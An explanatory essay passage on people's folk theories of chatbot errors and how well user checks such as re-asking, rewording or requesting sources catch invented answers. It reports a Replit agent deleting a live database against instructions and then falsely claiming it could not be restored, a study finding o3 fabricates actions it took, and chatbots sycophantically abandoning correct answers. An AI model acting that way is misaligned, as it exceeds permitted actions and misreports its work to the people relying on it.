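According to Lin, these beliefs arise when people overlook one of four distinctions. The autocomplete theory comes from confusing pretraining with the deployed system, as does the belief in a removable filter. Later training changes the same internal numbers that hold the model's knowledge, so that training isn't a separate filter that could be removed. People who think of a model as an average confuse the range of text it could produce with the sample on their screen, which may be bland because of the product's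 settings. The beliefs about memorised data and remembered users come from mixing up the three kinds of memory. People who see either a human mind or mere parroting in a model confuse competence at a task with agency, meaning beliefs, desires and intentions.

This scheme covers only some of the users' theories. The lookup theory resembles the belief in memorised data, and the intent theory is a form of the belief in a human-like mind. The bad-prompt and glitch theories have no counterpart, since Lin focuses more on what language models are than on why they make mistakes.

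Lin's best evidence that institutions hold folk theories comes from academic publishers' policies on AI, as they stood in April 2026. The Association for Psychological Science (APS) warns that models can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin objects that this treats language and science as opposites, regardless of which tools a system has or how an author checks its output. The APS and the publisher SAGE also warn that a model's knowledge may end at a certain date, without accounting for products that search the web. Both warn that models may copy long passages. Lin thinks this warning reflects the lookup theory and distracts from a more common problem, the uncredited borrowing of ideas.

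Some of this criticism seems too severe. The APS wrote only that models can produce such text, and they can. The publishers also ask authors to verify citations, which Lin approves of. This precaution doesn't depend on the doubtful explanation that comes with it, because an author can find out that a cited article doesn't exist whatever they or their publisher believe about language models.

### Six students and one false reference

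Suppose that six students receive the same invented article on shift work and memory, and each of them holds a different theory.

The lookup theorist still checks references only on obscure subjects. At the rate that Linardon and colleagues found for depression, a list of 20 references on a familiar subject would contain about one article that doesn't exist, and this student wouldn't look for it. The bad-data theorist decides that shift work is poorly documented and changes to a better-known subject. That will probably reduce the number of false references, but the student still can't tell which of the references are false.

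The classmate who holds the bad-prompt theory adds "use only real, published articles" to every question. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) gave three models a similar instruction, with web search turned off, and asked for references on the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and diseases. Of the 300 references they received, 85 did not exist. DeepSeek-V3 invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. The instruction didn't prevent these inventions, but it may have prevented others, since Seifi and Seyfi didn't test the same requests without it.

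Believing that the chatbot lied, or that it had a glitch, gives people no reason to look up the other references on the list. Those who think it lied accuse it, receive an apology and switch to a company that seems more honest, while those who blame a glitch report it and use the chatbot again after the next update.

A student who thinks of AI as autocomplete distrusts the whole list of references, and either looks up every one or stops asking a chatbot for them. Both responses would keep the invented article out of the essay. But the same student may also refuse to let an AI check the essay's statistics, and so miss a mistake the AI could have found.

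## Does it help to ask the AI to check itself?

A student who doubts a reference can ask the chatbot whether the article exists, but it may wrongly say yes. In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had invented for him was real, and it replied that it was.

Schwartz was working for Roberto Mata, who had sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart struck his knee during a flight. Avianca argued that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Schwartz wanted earlier decisions that would support a later deadline, but his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and knew about from press reports and his family. According to *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), the judge's ruling, Schwartz testified that he "falsely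 assumed" ChatGPT was "like a super search engine".

This is the lookup theory, and Schwartz wrote requests that fit it, such as "show me more cases". ChatGPT responded with summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist. One of them, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, begins as a claim over a man's death and then becomes another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

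Schwartz looked up the Varghese case and couldn't find it. Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find most of the cases either. Someone who believes a chatbot retrieves stored documents can explain this away, because a document may be in one database and missing from another. Schwartz testified that he had thought "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere" and that the case might be unpublished.

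He also asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and whether the other cases were fake. It replied that Varghese "does indeed exist" and that he could find the cases in Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases.

It is unclear when Schwartz asked. In May 2023 he gave the court screenshots of these replies and wrote that ChatGPT had assured him its content was reliable, which suggested he had asked before relying on the cases. In June he declared that he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions against Peter LoDuca, the colleague who had signed the filings, and that by then he already strongly suspected Varghese was fake. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm.

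The ruling establishes that ChatGPT answered that a case it had made up was real. It is weaker evidence of what Schwartz believed, because an honest mistake was his best defence and Castel did not accept his whole account. If his June version is true, he had already submitted the cases when he asked, so the question was not a safeguard. One lawyer's example also cannot show how often people who hold the lookup theory rely on a chatbot's confirmation in this way. But the theory does make the question seem sensible, because a search engine would look for the case again and find nothing.

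Courts have dealt with many invented cases since then. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI made up, mostly false citations. According to the legal technology company Vaquill, it contained 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States. Most involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Charlotin counts decisions, not filings, and includes some in which a party's use of AI was alleged but never confirmed. The number of filings with invented citations must be higher, since the database only includes citations that a court noticed and wrote about.

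### "Are you sure?"

ChatGPT stood by the Varghese case, but chatbots also back down when users doubt them, sometimes even when they are right. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025) reprints an example from the researchers Pütz and Esposito. A chatbot correctly confirmed that 9791 is a prime number. When the user asked "Are you now sure?", it apologised and replied that 9791 is not prime.

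Challenging an AI's answer is useful only if it changes wrong answers more often than right ones. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of change by disputing answers that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave to questions about mathematics and medicine. The mildest challenge only contradicted the model, while stronger ones added a claim of expertise, then reasons, then an invented source. The answer changed from wrong to right in 43.52% of all exchanges and from right to wrong in 14.66%.

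Both percentages are shares of all the exchanges, including those in which the first answer was wrong, so the second understates the risk that challenging a right answer will make it wrong. If 43.52% of answers changed from wrong to right, at most 56.48% were right to begin with. The 14.66% that changed from right to wrong therefore make up at least 26% of the right answers. By the same reasoning, at least 51% of the wrong answers became right.

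At these rates, a more accurate chatbot would end up with far fewer right answers. Suppose one gets 90 out of 100 questions right, and a user disputes every answer. At the minimum rates, about 23 right answers become wrong and 5 wrong answers become right, which leaves 72 right answers.

The benefit of just asking "Are you sure?" is probably smaller still. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which reuses the SycEval procedure, explains that the challenge contains an argument for the correct answer if the model's first answer was wrong, and for a plausible wrong answer if it was right. A real user who asks "Are you sure?" usually doesn't know the answer, so can't point the model towards it. Much of the 43.52% may show only that a model will accept the right answer when given it.

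*FIGS* (2026), a newer test of sycophancy, criticises SycEval for counting corrections as well as new mistakes as sycophancy, even though a model that corrects itself after a valid challenge has done the right thing. SycEval's overall sycophancy rate of about 58% includes both.

A chatbot can also replace one wrong answer with another, which neither kind of change covers. In one conversation Erdal studied, a user quoted lines from the hymn "Babylon is Fallen", and the chatbot attributed them to a different hymn. Each time the user objected, it apologised and named another wrong hymn. When the user supplied the right title, it replied that the lines were not from that hymn. A user who didn't know the title might have accepted the second wrong answer as a correction.

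Researchers also still use a shorter challenge, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) uses it to measure how often a model abandons a correct answer, so the test can't show whether the same words ever lead a model to correct a wrong one. The models that Fanous and colleagues tested are now far behind the best, and newer ones may change their answers less often when challenged. But that alone wouldn't make the question a good safeguard, because a model that never changes its answers also keeps the wrong ones.

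### "How confident are you?"

Some of the engineering students asked the chatbot how confident it was. The reply helps only if the stated confidence matches the model's accuracy and is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 20 references, states 90% confidence in each, and 18 are real. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but the student still has to look up all 20 to find the two false ones.

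On very hard questions, models' stated confidence was a poor match for their accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 questions written to challenge the best models. Kalai and colleagues report that in mid-2025 every published score on it was below 30%, and most models had a calibration error above 70%. A model that states 85% confidence in its answers and gets 15% of them right has an error of roughly that size. Models have improved a great deal since then, and an exam this hard probably shows them at their most overconfident.

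In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether models act on a sensible level of confidence. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the short factual questions in SimpleQA. In one version, they told the models that declining to answer would earn 75% of the credit for a right answer. Under this rule, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. The same threshold applies when a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and declining earns 0.

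With that penalty, all four models scored below zero, so each got less than 75% of its attempts right. They also scored below zero when the threshold was 90%.

The models did decline more questions as the threshold rose, so their confidence, though too high, seems to contain some information about their accuracy. A user can reasonably treat "I'm not sure" as a reason to check an answer, but "I'm 95% sure" isn't a good reason to skip checking. Damani and colleagues showed that training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate, but a user can't tell from the chat window how well a particular model does this.

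### "Why did you get that wrong?"

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs code for users. The agent deleted the app's live database, although Lemkin had told it to make no changes. When he questioned it, the agent admitted the deletion and said that it had "panicked" and that he could not restore the data. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, which recovered the database, and he reported online that the agent had been wrong about this.

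The agent's statements about the deletion, the chance of recovery, and its own panic deserve different amounts of trust. Lemkin could confirm the deletion by looking at the database, and he could test the claim about recovery by trying to restore the data. But he had no way to check whether anything like panic had occurred. Panic would make sense as an explanation from a frightened employee, but it didn't help him prevent another deletion. The false claim about recovery was the most dangerous, because a user who believed it would have given up on data that still existed.

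Erdal found several such explanations in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. One user asked for a link to a laptop manufacturer's support page and got three that didn't work. After the user complained, the chatbot replied that the link might have changed "since I last checked". It had never checked, because the chatbot in WildChat had no access to the web (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025, *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*).

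Another user asked the chatbot why it had given the wrong number for an asteroid, adding "did you hallucinate?" The chatbot said no and attributed the mistake to an error in the information provided. But when the user asked where it had found that information, it replied that the number had not come from any specific source.

A third user had told the chatbot to play a character that makes up answers when it doesn't know them. After several links turned out to be dead, the user asked whether it had made up the websites. The chatbot replied, "You got me there!" and apologised for misleading the user, who then scolded it for bad behaviour.

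Erdal argues that such explanations mirror whatever the user's question implies, so a chatbot confesses when asked about deception and makes excuses when a user complains about poor service. If this is right, asking a chatbot why it made a mistake can teach people a false theory of its mistakes. The user with the fake websites had begun to suspect the chatbot of lying, and its confession seemed to prove the intent theory. The user with the laptop was told that the chatbot checks its links, which would support the lookup theory.

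According to Erdal, a language model has no memory of why it produced an earlier reply. This is fair for the chatbots in WildChat, which had only the text of the conversation. A current agent may keep a record of the commands it has run, so it has a better basis for reporting what it did than for explaining why. Even those reports can be false. O'Brien and colleagues quote an analysis of OpenAI's o3 that found the model "frequently fabricates actions it took" and justifies the fabrications when users confront it.

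Some people still check a model's work by asking it to explain itself. O'Brien and colleagues describe a developer who asked a model why it had suggested certain code and was confident that the answer would reflect its actual reasoning. They also cite earlier studies in which some programmers' only check was to ask the model to explain its code. An explanation can be useful if it contains something the programmer can test, such as a claim about what a function returns. But a sensible explanation is not evidence that the code works, because the model can explain faulty code just as fluently.

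### Asking the same question again

All these questions refer to an answer already in the conversation. A user can instead ask the original question again in a new chat. The model then answers without seeing its first answer, and if the two answers disagree, at least one is wrong.

Kalai and colleagues tested an automated form of this safeguard on the same four models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. It kept the first answer if they were and abstained otherwise. The table gives the results as shares of all questions, with the wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

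| Model | Right, one answer | Right, after comparing two | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, after comparing two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

GPT-5 gave 30 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 7 fewer right ones. This is a good trade for a user, who can look up the answer when two answers disagree instead of giving up. For the 7 right answers, the user loses only the time it takes to confirm them.

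Agreement is less informative. Of the answers GPT-5 kept because they were consistent, a quarter were still wrong (14 out of 56). The share was about 13% for Gemini 3 Pro and 37% for Claude Opus 4.5. SimpleQA questions are harder than most things people ask a chatbot, so these shares would probably be lower in ordinary use. They are still too high to treat a repeated answer as confirmed.

Asking twice exposes an invented birthday almost every time. If a model knows nothing about a person's birthday and picks each of the 365 dates with equal probability, its two answers will match by chance, letting the mistake get through, only once in 365 attempts.

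Suppose many websites have copied the same wrong date from one another, and the model gives that date 95% of the time. The chance that it gives the wrong date twice in a row is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The chance that it does so three times in a row is still about 86%. Asking again shows how consistently the model gives an answer, but it can consistently give a wrong one.

Many guesses fall between these extremes. If a model chooses among three wrong dates with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, two answers will match 38% of the time (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04). The same arithmetic explains why the models in the experiment lost some right answers. If a model gives the correct date 70% of the time, a correct first answer will be followed by a different one 30% of the time.

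A conversation in Erdal's study shows why the chat has to be new. A user asked GPT-3.5 to write about Nancy B. v. Hôtel-Dieu de Québec, a real Canadian case about a patient's right to refuse treatment. It wrote that the case concerned a woman who had been sterilised without her consent. The user repeated the name of the case in the same chat and got the same story. Half a minute later the user asked in a new chat, and GPT-3.5 said the case concerned a 17-year-old with cancer whose parents refused to let her have blood transfusions. Both stories were false. The different answer in the new chat showed that GPT-3.5 was guessing, which someone who asked twice in the first chat would have missed because the answers there matched.

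The student with the false reference could use this method too, by giving a new chat only the title and asking who wrote the article. This would probably work better than asking whether the article is real, because a yes or no may match the earlier answer by chance, while made-up authors are more likely to change from one chat to the next. Even if the names matched, the student would still have to look up the article.

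### Asking a different model

Asking a second model can reveal a mistake that the first one repeats, unless both make it. The three chatbots that got "PGGB" wrong each gave a different answer, so anyone who compared two of them would have seen that something was wrong, even if each chatbot had repeated its answer every time it was asked.

Agreement between two models is stronger evidence when they make mistakes for different reasons. Suppose each gets 20% of questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on only 4% of questions, and even then they will often give different answers. But if both learned the same falsehoods from the same websites, they could be wrong on the same 20% and give the same answer each time, so asking the second model would catch no mistakes. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so real models probably fall between these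 two cases, and closer to the second for popular misconceptions.

Asking a second model whether the first model's answer is correct gives it an answer to agree with. Like the AI graders that accept long wrong answers, it might then approve a detailed and confident falsehood. Users can avoid this by asking the second model the original question and comparing the answers, though they then have to decide which to believe when the answers differ.

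### What users do in practice

Conversation logs show what people type when no researcher is asking them to explain themselves. O'Brien and colleagues randomly sampled 500 conversations about Python programming from a filtered part of WildChat and looked for requests that the chatbot could not fulfil. In 50 of them, at least two researchers agreed that the user might have a misconception. In 20 of these 50, the request required access to a website. In 14, the user wanted checks that required running the code, which the chatbot couldn't do.

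Several of these programmers asked the AI to check itself. One wrote, "Just make sure the function is error proof." Another asked, "Will this one work or no?" A third asked whether the chatbot had called a function to make it run. In one conversation, the chatbot printed a program's simulated output without being asked, and a user could easily have mistaken it for the result of a real test.

It is hard to infer users' beliefs from such messages. A programmer may write "error proof" hoping for better code, without imagining that the chatbot will run anything. Three other researchers who labelled a sample of the conversations agreed only moderately with the original labels. O'Brien and colleagues leave what happened after these requests to future work, so the study doesn't show whether a false assurance led anyone to use faulty code. Many chatbots can now run code, so the same request makes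 more sense today, but only if the user knows whether the chatbot has actually run the program.

Erdal looked more closely at what follows an error, but in far fewer conversations. From nearly a million conversations, Erdal kept about 98,000 longer English ones and searched them for signs of trouble, such as a user writing "wrong" or a chatbot apologising repeatedly. This produced 24 conversations in which a user pursued an error over several messages, and Erdal analysed six in detail. The users corrected the chatbot, tested it with questions they could already answer, asked it to account for itself, complained, or gave up and started again.

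These users had all noticed the error, usually because they knew the answer or had followed a link. The method could not find people who believed a false answer, or who asked "Are you sure?" once and accepted the reply. It therefore shows how people deal with a known mistake but reveals little about how they discover one.

Even for these users, the chatbot's own corrections helped little. The user writing about Nancy B. corrected the chatbot twice, and each time it agreed and then produced another false account. It got the case right only after the user pasted in 175 words from a reliable source, and it mostly repeated those words. In its next paragraph, it wrote that Nancy B.'s parents had opposed her decision, although according to the pasted text her family had come to accept it.

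Another user wanted ancient Greek texts about the crowns given to Olympic athletes. The chatbot quoted a passage from the travel writer Pausanias and gave a working link to the section it supposedly came from. The user opened the link, couldn't find the passage and said so. The chatbot apologised, gave the same link and quoted a longer version of the passage. The user then asked for the full text of the section, which they already had open on the website, and got an even longer version. Comparing this with the real text, the user could see that the chatbot was inventing the passage, and left without replying.

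## Does it help to word the request differently?

Many users respond to a bad answer by rewording the request instead of challenging the answer. They add "you are an expert", say please, or write "use only real, published articles". According to the bad-prompt theory, mistakes come from poorly worded requests, so rewording is the obvious remedy. The theory is easy to believe because wording does affect the answer.

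In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 198 very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and asked each question 100 times in each wording. One wording began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question". On one question, GPT-4o gave the right answer 61 percentage points more often with one of these openings than with the other. On a different question, the gap was 63 points in the opposite direction. Over the whole test, GPT-4o did about equally well with both.

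A user who replaces "please" with an order and sees a wrong answer become right may have found a better wording for that question. But the same change is about as likely to hurt as to help on the next question, and nobody can predict which.

### Is a hallucination the user's fault?

*Hallucination as a User Error*, a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, predicts that people will come to blame hallucinations on users. The blogger had co-written a paper on invented economics citations, and a reader objected that it tested only GPT-4o, which the reader thought too weak to use. In the view the post describes, a user who gets a false answer should have chosen a better model, written a better prompt or not used a language model for the task.

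Strong evidence supports the advice about models. For *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) made up 200 names of bacteria, such as "Solispira lumina", and asked 57 models how much they knew about each species. Every model got the same instructions, which included replying "NA" if the name was not real. The share of invented species that a model rated as known ranged from 0.5% to 92%, a bigger difference than most changes of wording make.

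A user who picks the most capable model doesn't necessarily get the one that guesses least, though. GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap version of GPT-5, had the lowest rate, while GPT-5 itself had a rate of 2.5%.

The advice about prompts is right when a request leaves something out. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on requests that required a software tool, such as one that searches for restaurants. When the user omitted a detail that the tool needed, models tended to invent it instead of stopping. Supplying the detail removes the need to guess. For the same reason, pasting in a reliable text finally produced a correct answer about the Nancy B. case.

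But more detail isn't always better. *Who's Asking?* (2025) found that what users said about themselves affected the accuracy of the answers. On a test of biomedical research questions, models lost up to 55% of their original accuracy when the personal details were unrelated to the subject.

Sometimes the user can't know that the wording is risky. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) covers 17 models and impossible programming requests. The share of hallucinated replies differed by 21 percentage points between requests framed as documentation and those framed as questions. Someone who doesn't realise that a task is impossible has no reason to look for the safer frame. Blaming the user is fair when a request omits an obvious detail, but it doesn't help anyone recognise a false answer to a clear question.

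A reworded request can add a missing detail, permit the model to decline, or urge it to do better. Urging is the least promising of the three, because it gives the model no new information and no alternative when it lacks an answer.

### Expert roles, threats and flattery

"You are an expert" is probably the best-known phrase of this kind. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested it on six models, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and other tests in which an AI grader scored longer answers. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a very short description of an expert and to 66.3% with a long one.

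The expert role improved the style of some answers. An email asking a supervisor for feedback gained a subject line and specific questions, and its score rose from 7 to 9 out of 10. But when Hu and colleagues asked a model for the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice, it gave the right answer, 35/36, without a role and a wrong one as a mathematics expert. An expert role could therefore mislead users who judge an answer by how professional it sounds.

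Two models trained to reason at length did benefit from expert roles in reasoning, programming and science. But they benefited about as much when the role was unrelated to the question, so the expertise itself doesn't seem to have mattered.

Threats and flattery have less consistent effects. In the second of their two papers called *Mind Your Tone* (2026), Dobariya and Kumar put 570 MMLU questions to four models in seven tones, ten times each. A threatening question might begin "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you", and a flattering one told the model that it was never wrong. The table gives the percentage of right answers in five of the tones.

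| Model | Neutral | Very polite | Very rude | Flattering | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 80.3 | 78.0 | 78.1 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 89.8 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 72.6 | 67.0 | 60.5 | 64.2 |

Threats raised one model's score by about 1 point and lowered the other three models' scores by 2 to 11 points. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that a question's tone affects how much reasoning a model does, but they call this speculative. These models are well behind today's best, which may react differently. Still, plain questions never scored more than about 2 points below the best tone, while a threat or a compliment sometimes lowered scores by 10 points or more.

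Other experiments give users little reason to put more effort into their tone. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), neutral or very polite questions got better answers than very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026), expressing joy, anger, insecurity or encouragement changed accuracy by about 2% at most.

Telling a model "do not hallucinate" could work only if it could tell which of its statements are false and would otherwise make them anyway. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a more specific instruction to decide whether to answer based on the model's own uncertainty. That made a negligible difference, so "do not hallucinate" seems unlikely to do much. Neither that instruction nor the promise of a tip gives the model a fact it lacks.

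### How chance makes a phrase seem to work

One reason people recommend these phrases, even if they do so little, is that a chatbot can give different answers to the same wording.

Suppose a chatbot gets a certain kind of question right 60% of the time, whatever the wording. A user gets a wrong answer, adds "you are an expert" and asks again. The new answer has a 60% chance of being right, so the phrase will seem to work for six in ten users who try it.

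A more careful user might ask three such questions with the phrase and three without it. Even if the phrase does nothing, the questions with it will still get better results about 34% of the time. If 1,000 people ran this test, about 340 would see what looks like evidence that the phrase works, and they are probably more likely to tell their friends than the 660 who saw no improvement.

Small improvements are almost impossible to detect this way. A user would need about 1,400 separate answers with each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 81% to 85%.

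Researchers can also read too much into a small test. Dobariya and Kumar's first paper, *Mind Your Tone* (2025), reported that rudeness improved GPT-4o's answers. They asked it 50 questions, ten times in each tone. It got 80.8% right when the questions were very polite and 84.8% when they were very rude, for example "I know you are not smart, but try this". The 4-point gap amounts to two questions out of 50. Repeating the test ten times shows how steady the score is on those questions, but not whether other questions would give the same result.

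When Dobariya and Kumar repeated the 50-question test in February 2026, very polite questions scored 82.2% and very rude ones 82.6%, so someone who had switched from being very polite to ChatGPT to being very rude after the first test would have gained almost nothing. Neutral questions, which had done better than very polite ones in the first test, did worst of all in the second.

### "Think step by step" and "be brief"

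Asking a model to think step by step has a better reason behind it than insulting the model does. A language model writes its answer in order, so any reasoning it writes first can affect the conclusion.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which somebody mixes two fruit drinks, spills some and asks how much water is left. Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, began by answering "16 liters". It then worked out the correct figure, 15 litres, but kept calculating and ended up back at 16. Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, did the working first and got 15.

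Adding "Let's think step by step" raised Llama's accuracy on school maths problems from 67.3% to 81.4%. The gain was only about 2 points for Mathstral and Qwen2.5, two models with stronger reasoning, because they usually wrote out their working anyway. Many current models also reason before answering without being told to, so the phrase probably adds little for them.

Reasoning also can't supply missing facts, such as a birthday the model has never seen. It may even make a model more likely to answer when it lacks the facts. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), a set of tests that includes unanswerable questions, reasoning models gave more right answers than ordinary models but were worse at declining when they should.

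Asking for a short answer can make errors more likely. Le Jeune and colleagues asked 17 models about false stories, including some from satirical websites. When the researchers also asked for brief answers, 11 of the models became significantly worse at resisting the falsehoods, by up to 20%. One question was which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. Explaining that the story is a joke takes a sentence or two, which is longer than answering "Italy".

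Users can also make an error more likely by sounding sure of themselves. Ten of the 17 models were less likely to reject a false claim when the user introduced it with a confident phrase like "I firmly believe that" than with a tentative one like "Could it be true that". The difference was as large as 15%. This is sycophancy, and users can easily reduce it by asking a neutral question.

### "Say so if you don't know"

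If models guess because tests reward it, giving them permission to decline makes sense, and it can have a very large effect. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) put short factual questions to 12 versions of small, openly available models. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the average share of questions they declined rose from 20% to 91%. But when told never to abstain, the same models got between 35% and 61% of the questions right, so they must have declined many questions they could have answered correctly.

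A model may decline to answer for reasons that have little to do with uncertainty. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding "Unknown" as a third option to true-or-false questions lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points. An unrelated word in place of "Unknown" had a similar effect, so the models seem to have been reacting partly to the extra option itself. Adding "Unknown" to multiple-choice questions made little difference.

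*Dr. No* (2026) reports that an instruction to abstain helped models decline unanswerable questions about images, but that their accuracy on answerable ones collapsed. *AbstentionBench* reports more encouraging results from a similar instruction, which made models decline more often without making their refusals much less appropriate.

Giving a model permission not to answer may also help least with the models that most often claim to recognize invented things. Münch and colleagues tried three versions of a question about invented bacteria. The second and third told the model to reply "NA" if the name wasn't real. Llama 3 8B, a small model, rated 98% of the invented species as known in the first version and 97.5% in the second. The rate fell to 74% in the third, which also described each level of knowledge in detail. For larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rate was 1.5%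 or lower in every version.

A user loses little by giving a model permission to say "I don't know", because they can still ask for a best guess or look up the answer. The danger is trusting any answer the model does give. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday even though it had permission to decline.

### Telling the model what a mistake costs

A user can go further and say how bad a wrong answer would be. With a stated penalty of 3 points, for example, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

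In a SimpleQA experiment with four leading models, Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the scoring rule helps. The table shows the results with a penalty of 1. The researchers applied the penalty in both columns but told the models about the scoring in only one.

| Model | Points per 100 questions, rule not stated | Points per 100 questions, rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 |
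| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 |

All four models did better when given the rule. The effect also worked in the other direction. When told never to decline, Claude Opus 4.5 got 46% of the questions right instead of 37%, so it had been declining some questions it could answer correctly.

Higher penalties made the models decline more often, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question. Suppose a model attempts 60 questions under a penalty of 3 and gets 42 right. Its score is 42 − 3 × 18 = −12. To break even, it would need to get 45 right or decline four of the questions it got wrong.

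Moon explains that to follow such a rule, a model must be able to decline, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the stated threshold. A user's instruction can supply the threshold but not the estimate. The four leading models were overconfident, which suggests that poor estimates were a large part of their problem.

Smaller models can fail to follow a confidence threshold even when they don't have to estimate the probability themselves. Moon showed them a possible answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked them to either give it or abstain under a stated threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037. This helps to explain why refusals jumped from 20% to 91%. The models were responding to the words "I abstain", since raising the threshold from 50% to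 90% didn't make them decline more often.

Some leading models ignore penalties too. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 models on questions in school maths, medicine and graduate-level science, with warnings of penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically declined fewer than 1% of the questions, although they got more than 10% wrong. These results may differ from Kalai and colleagues' partly because the questions were different, since a model can always attempt a calculation, while an obscure name may be plainly unfamiliar.

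Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't override training that rewards any answer over none. Developers, unlike users, can change that training. When the researchers built a penalty of 10 for wrong answers into the training of a small model, its wrong answers on competition maths fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, and it declined to answer about a third of the problems.

Users can apply the threshold themselves by asking for a confidence percentage with each answer and looking up any answer below a cut-off that suits the stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* reports that applying such a rule to the models' stated confidence improved scores on Humanity's Last Exam. But the method depends on accurate stated confidence, and that confidence is often too high.

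## Does it help to ask for sources or check elsewhere?

Some of the engineering students checked an answer by asking the chatbot where its information came from. This is more useful if the chatbot has searched the web, because it can then link to pages it has just retrieved. Without search, it can only write more text, so it may invent the source as well as the claim. Either way, someone still has to open the source and read it to confirm the claim.

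It is easy to confuse these situations because they can look the same on the screen, as a claim followed by a source.

### Asking a model to name its sources

A model without search has usually learned a claim from many texts and keeps no record of which ones. When somebody asks for the source, it can at best name a publication that would plausibly contain the claim. Even if that publication exists and agrees with the claim, the model may not have learned the claim from it.

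Repeating a request for sources doesn't solve the problem. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use AI tools for tasks they had already planned. One, who was working in an area with little earlier research, asked ChatGPT for sources three times. It invented references in an academic format and kept repeating the same two links, which were only partly relevant.

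Stricter instructions may even increase reference errors. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, write 36 academic-style documents under different instructions. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had a higher rate of invalid or inconsistent references, while those written without such requirements more often contained unsupported claims. The sample is small, but the result is plausible because fewer real publications satisfy a stricter request. The models in Naser's study likewise invented more references when asked for recent work.

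Asking for sources is still useful, since anyone can look up a reference, and a bare claim gives the user nothing to look up.

### How a chatbot finds its links

When a chatbot searches the web, the software copies passages from web pages and the model answers from them. In many systems, the model also writes the markers that become links. If somebody asks how many people died in a recent earthquake, the model can copy the number from a passage instead of producing it from memory. Similarly, GPT-3.5 finally got the Nancy B. case right when a user pasted in a reliable text.

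This can go wrong in several ways. The chatbot may not search at all, even when it can. It may find an outdated page, or copy a passage without the sentence that qualifies it. While writing, the model can mix what it has just read with what it learned in training. It can also link a sentence to a page that doesn't support it.

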